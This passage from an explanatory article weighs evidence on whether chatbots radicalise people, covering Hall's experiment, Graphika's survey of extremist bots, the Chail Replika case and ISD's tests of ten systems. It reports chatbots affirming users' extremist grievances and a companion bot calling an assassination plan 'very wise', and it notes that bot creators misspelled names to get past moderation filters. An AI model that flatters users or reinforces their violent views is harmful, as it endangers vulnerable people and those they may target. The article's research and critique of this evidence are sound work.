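Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, that adults' chat histories will move with it so they can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred. State regulators were still objecting in early December. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and if it approves the sales, the company expects to complete them at the end of the month.

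## What does the experiment show about chatbots and radicalisation?

Hall's experiment is good evidence that terrorist chatbots existed on Character.AI and were easy to make. It is much weaker evidence of chatbot radicalisation, in which a person adopts violent extremist views through conversation with a chatbot, because Hall did not adopt such views himself.

Hall was never likely to be radicalised, because he specialises in terrorism law and knew he was talking to a machine. His resistance does not show how a lonely 15-year-old would have reacted.

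To measure the danger, a researcher would need to know how many such bots existed, how many people talked to them, and what those people believed before and afterwards. Hall published none of this. Even a complete list of terrorist characters would not show how often they talked about terrorism, since, according to Hall, a bin Laden bot will talk about cake if asked.

### How many extremist bots were there?

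The most useful count comes from *Character Flaws* (2025) by Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Its analysts searched Character.AI and four similar platforms using keywords about violent extremism, looking for characters that were active at the end of January 2025. Every platform had some hateful or violent extremist characters, but none had more than 50 among its tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. The same project found more than 10,000 chatbots that presented themselves as sexualised children or took part in role-play about them.

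Few of the extremist characters resembled al-Adna. They included six Adolf Hitlers, racist caricatures that seemed to exist for users to abuse, and about a dozen versions of Luigi Mangione, whom US prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive. The Hitler characters repeated Hitler's ideology, but most of the mass-shooter characters were for erotic role-play, with the killings as backstory. None of the examples Graphika describes plays an Islamic State recruiter.

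The true number was probably higher, because Graphika noticed that creators misspelled names, almost certainly to get past moderation filters, and a keyword search can miss those names too. The search also took place 13 months after Hall's article, and it counted characters rather than conversations, so a very popular bot would count the same as one that nobody used.

Graphika also found that people with eating disorders swapped tips on building anorexia "coaches" and makers of sexual characters held competitions, but bots that just repeated extremist ideology seemed to be the work of individuals acting alone. This fits Hall's guess about pranksters and experimenters better than an organised recruitment campaign.

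### Allen's conversations

Allen tried several Character.AI bots for his December 2025 article. One imitated Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher who described himself as a "superfascist". It recommended the National Socialist Network, a real Australian group, as a "place to begin the path" to becoming a fascist. Another, based on the far-right "Save Europe" memes, rejected violence but endorsed several anti-immigration groups and praised the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. Both bots kept steering Allen towards their cause, while the bot named after the Christchurch attacker produced nonsense about glitter.

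A character's name is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave. Allen found the bot named after a mass murderer harmless, while the one named after a philosopher directed him to an organisation he could have contacted the same day. However, his tests have the same weaknesses as Hall's, because he picked the characters, did not publish his prompts and is a specialist in the far right.

Allen concluded that terrorist chatbots were "more a spectre than a reality". The technology allowed them, but he found little evidence that extremists were building them. A character on a site like Character.AI also can't start conversations with strangers, so it could recruit only people curious enough to find it and keep talking. Recruiters would need large numbers of bots that could contact people unprompted, and Allen doubted that this was feasible yet or that such bots would stay online despite attempts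 to remove them.

Allen also criticises Hall's annex for treating the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning that terrorist chatbots could create a "new radicalisation dynamic". He finds it unclear whether Hall meant products made for sexual role-play or the much larger market in artificial romance. Either way, he argues, demand for artificial girlfriends is not evidence of demand for artificial terrorists. He prefers the precedent of chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, and of a Massachusetts stalker who created three explicit bots impersonating one of his victims, because if criminals can make such bots, a capable terrorist group can too.

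Allen is right that Hall's inference is a leap, but a footnote in the annex makes it look less strange. Hall had searched an app store for "AI Friend" and "Replika", so he seems to have been thinking of companion apps in general. He may have meant that many people grow attached to chatbots and that this makes them easier to influence. He knew of one case that seemed to support this.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

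On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. According to Hall's annex, when Chail told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise".

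A judge sentenced Chail to nine years' custody in October 2023, less than three months before Hall's article. Melley's Associated Press report, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), described Chail as a man whom a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged to kill, but the court's account is more complicated.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) found that earlier in 2021, before he became mentally ill, Chail had thought of killing the Queen. Chail said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December and told his chatbot, Sarai, three days later that he was an assassin. The chatbot therefore cannot have given him the idea, and it had just over three weeks to strengthen it.

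Sarai may have both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it. During those weeks it told Chail that he was not mad, reassured him about acting earlier than planned and agreed that they would be united in death. It also told him that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and given himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that explanation.

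Of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence, one who had treated Chail thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the bot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's expert disagreed with much of the diagnosis but also thought the bot's supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions. The judge concluded that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he was talking to an angel through the app, but did not find that the chatbot had radicalised him. He ordered that Chail stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

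Sarai also differed from al-Adna in being a virtual girlfriend with no cause to promote. Chail supplied all the ideology himself, including a belief that he was a Sith Lord from *Star Wars*. Al-Adna promoted a cause but, as far as anyone knows, no user had a relationship with it that lasted longer than Hall's visit. Hall calls the Chail case only "terrorism-adjacent".

### Cases since Chail

Hall wrote in his 2025 report that he knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. Allen points out that this is no longer true and lists five cases from 2025: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on police in Israel, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a Finnish school and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. In each case, the suspects reportedly used AI to help them prepare. That is a serious problem,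 but a person who asks a chatbot for practical help may have decided on violence long before.

A French case comes closer to an example of radicalisation by a chatbot. A 17-year-old accused of preparing a jihadist attack claims that ChatGPT was partly responsible for his views. The case was still going through the courts in December 2025, and a defendant has an obvious reason to shift blame onto the chatbot.

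The most disputed case is the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) distinguishes between AI as an "instrument" for planning violence and AI as an "environment" that shapes a person's grievances, and he thinks Tumbler Ridge is the clearest example of the second. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT built up a detailed picture of the shooter over several months and responded to her grievances with empathy. They also allege that staff wanted to alert the Canadian police after the company's systems flagged her account in June 2025, but that its leaders decided only to close the account. She then opened a new account.

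These are claims by people suing the company, and the shooter has no clear political cause in the published account. Varga also has a commercial interest, because his firm has developed software that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalisation. He accepts that the recent cases do not prove a single causal pathway. Neither he nor Allen cites a court or official inquiry that found a chatbot had radicalised any of the attackers.

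### The agreeable chatbot

Three days after his article on terrorist chatbots, Allen published *You Talkin' to Me?* (2025), about a danger he considers more likely in the near term. He argues that an ordinary chatbot can push a vulnerable person towards violence simply by agreeing with them. The user describes a grievance and the chatbot replies sympathetically. Each reply is based on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier sympathy, so the conversation can move far from reality with nobody to object.

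Allen compares this with the case of John Hinckley, who was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver* and shot President Reagan in 1981. Hinckley was the only one of the film's huge number of viewers to shoot a president. Allen thinks a chatbot is far more likely to contribute to such an act because, unlike a film, it adapts to each user. He gives no figures for this and expects such cases to remain very rare. He does cite research on users, which suggests that a chatbot's agreement or simulated empathy may increase their "attitude extremity and overconfidence".

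Hall partly anticipated the objection that he was the wrong test subject. His annex suggests that a closed loop would matter most for "lonely and unhappy individuals" who are already drawn to nihilism or extreme answers and have nobody to contradict them. He also worried about children. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), he said that a chatbot gives its advice "in people's bedrooms", where other people cannot disagree with it. He thought this could produce conspiracy theories or a deep distrust of democracy even where it did not lead to violence. These remarks are a reasonable answer to the objection because they identify more suitable subjects, but they remain a prediction, with little evidence behind them except the Chail case.

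Much of the later evidence, like Hall's, concerns what chatbots write rather than how it affects readers. An article for CREST, a British centre for security research, calls chatbot radicalisation a "real potential threat". It cites antisemitic output from Grok and from Gab's chatbot, but no case of either radicalising someone.

ISD, the think tank that had backed Hall's call for legislation, has since tested chatbots much more systematically. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, examined ten systems. Two analysts talked separately to each system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject they played a curious newcomer, a committed believer and a believer who wanted to act. This produced 180 conversations of ten prompts each. For each scenario, both analysts opened with the same two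 prompts, which the study publishes, and then followed a loose script. They scored all 1,800 replies for risk from one to five.

They also recorded how often a system mainly affirmed what the user had said without challenging it:

| System | Replies that mainly affirmed the user's view |
|---|---|
| Nomi (companion) | 48.9% |
| Replika (companion) | 42.5% |
| Gemini | 23.9% |
| Character.AI (companion) | 20.6% |
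| Llama, through Meta AI | 19.4% |
| ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | 3.3% to 7.2% |

The tenth system was Arya, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of its 180 replies, 162 were high-risk, compared with about one in 30 for the other nine systems. Among those nine, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. The riskier replies tended to endorse conspiracy theories and rarely called directly for violence.

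These figures support Allen's concern about agreeable companions, although Character.AI did better than the other two and most often challenged the user. That result gives little reassurance about al-Adna, because the analysts had set up their Character.AI bot as a loyal, edgy friend, whereas al-Adna's creator had set him up as a leader of Islamic State. The analysts were also only pretending to be extremists, so the study measured what the bots wrote, not whether it would have changed anyone's beliefs. Its claim that Chail's fantasy grew into a justification for murder through his talks with Sarai is hard to reconcile with the judge's chronology.

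The study casts doubt on Hall's claim that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on the prompt. Dukić and colleagues found that the design of the system mattered more. Given the same opening prompts, Arya encouraged extremism in most of its replies, while Claude never actively encouraged it and consistently tried to calm the conversation. The prompt may determine the topic, but the people who build the model and write the persona have a great deal of influence over what the chatbot says about it. Hall told Index on Censorship that it was "very hard to see" how an engineer could be liable for text that depended so heavily on the user's questions. That argument is weaker for a system like Arya, which gave dangerous answers to almost everything the analysts asked.
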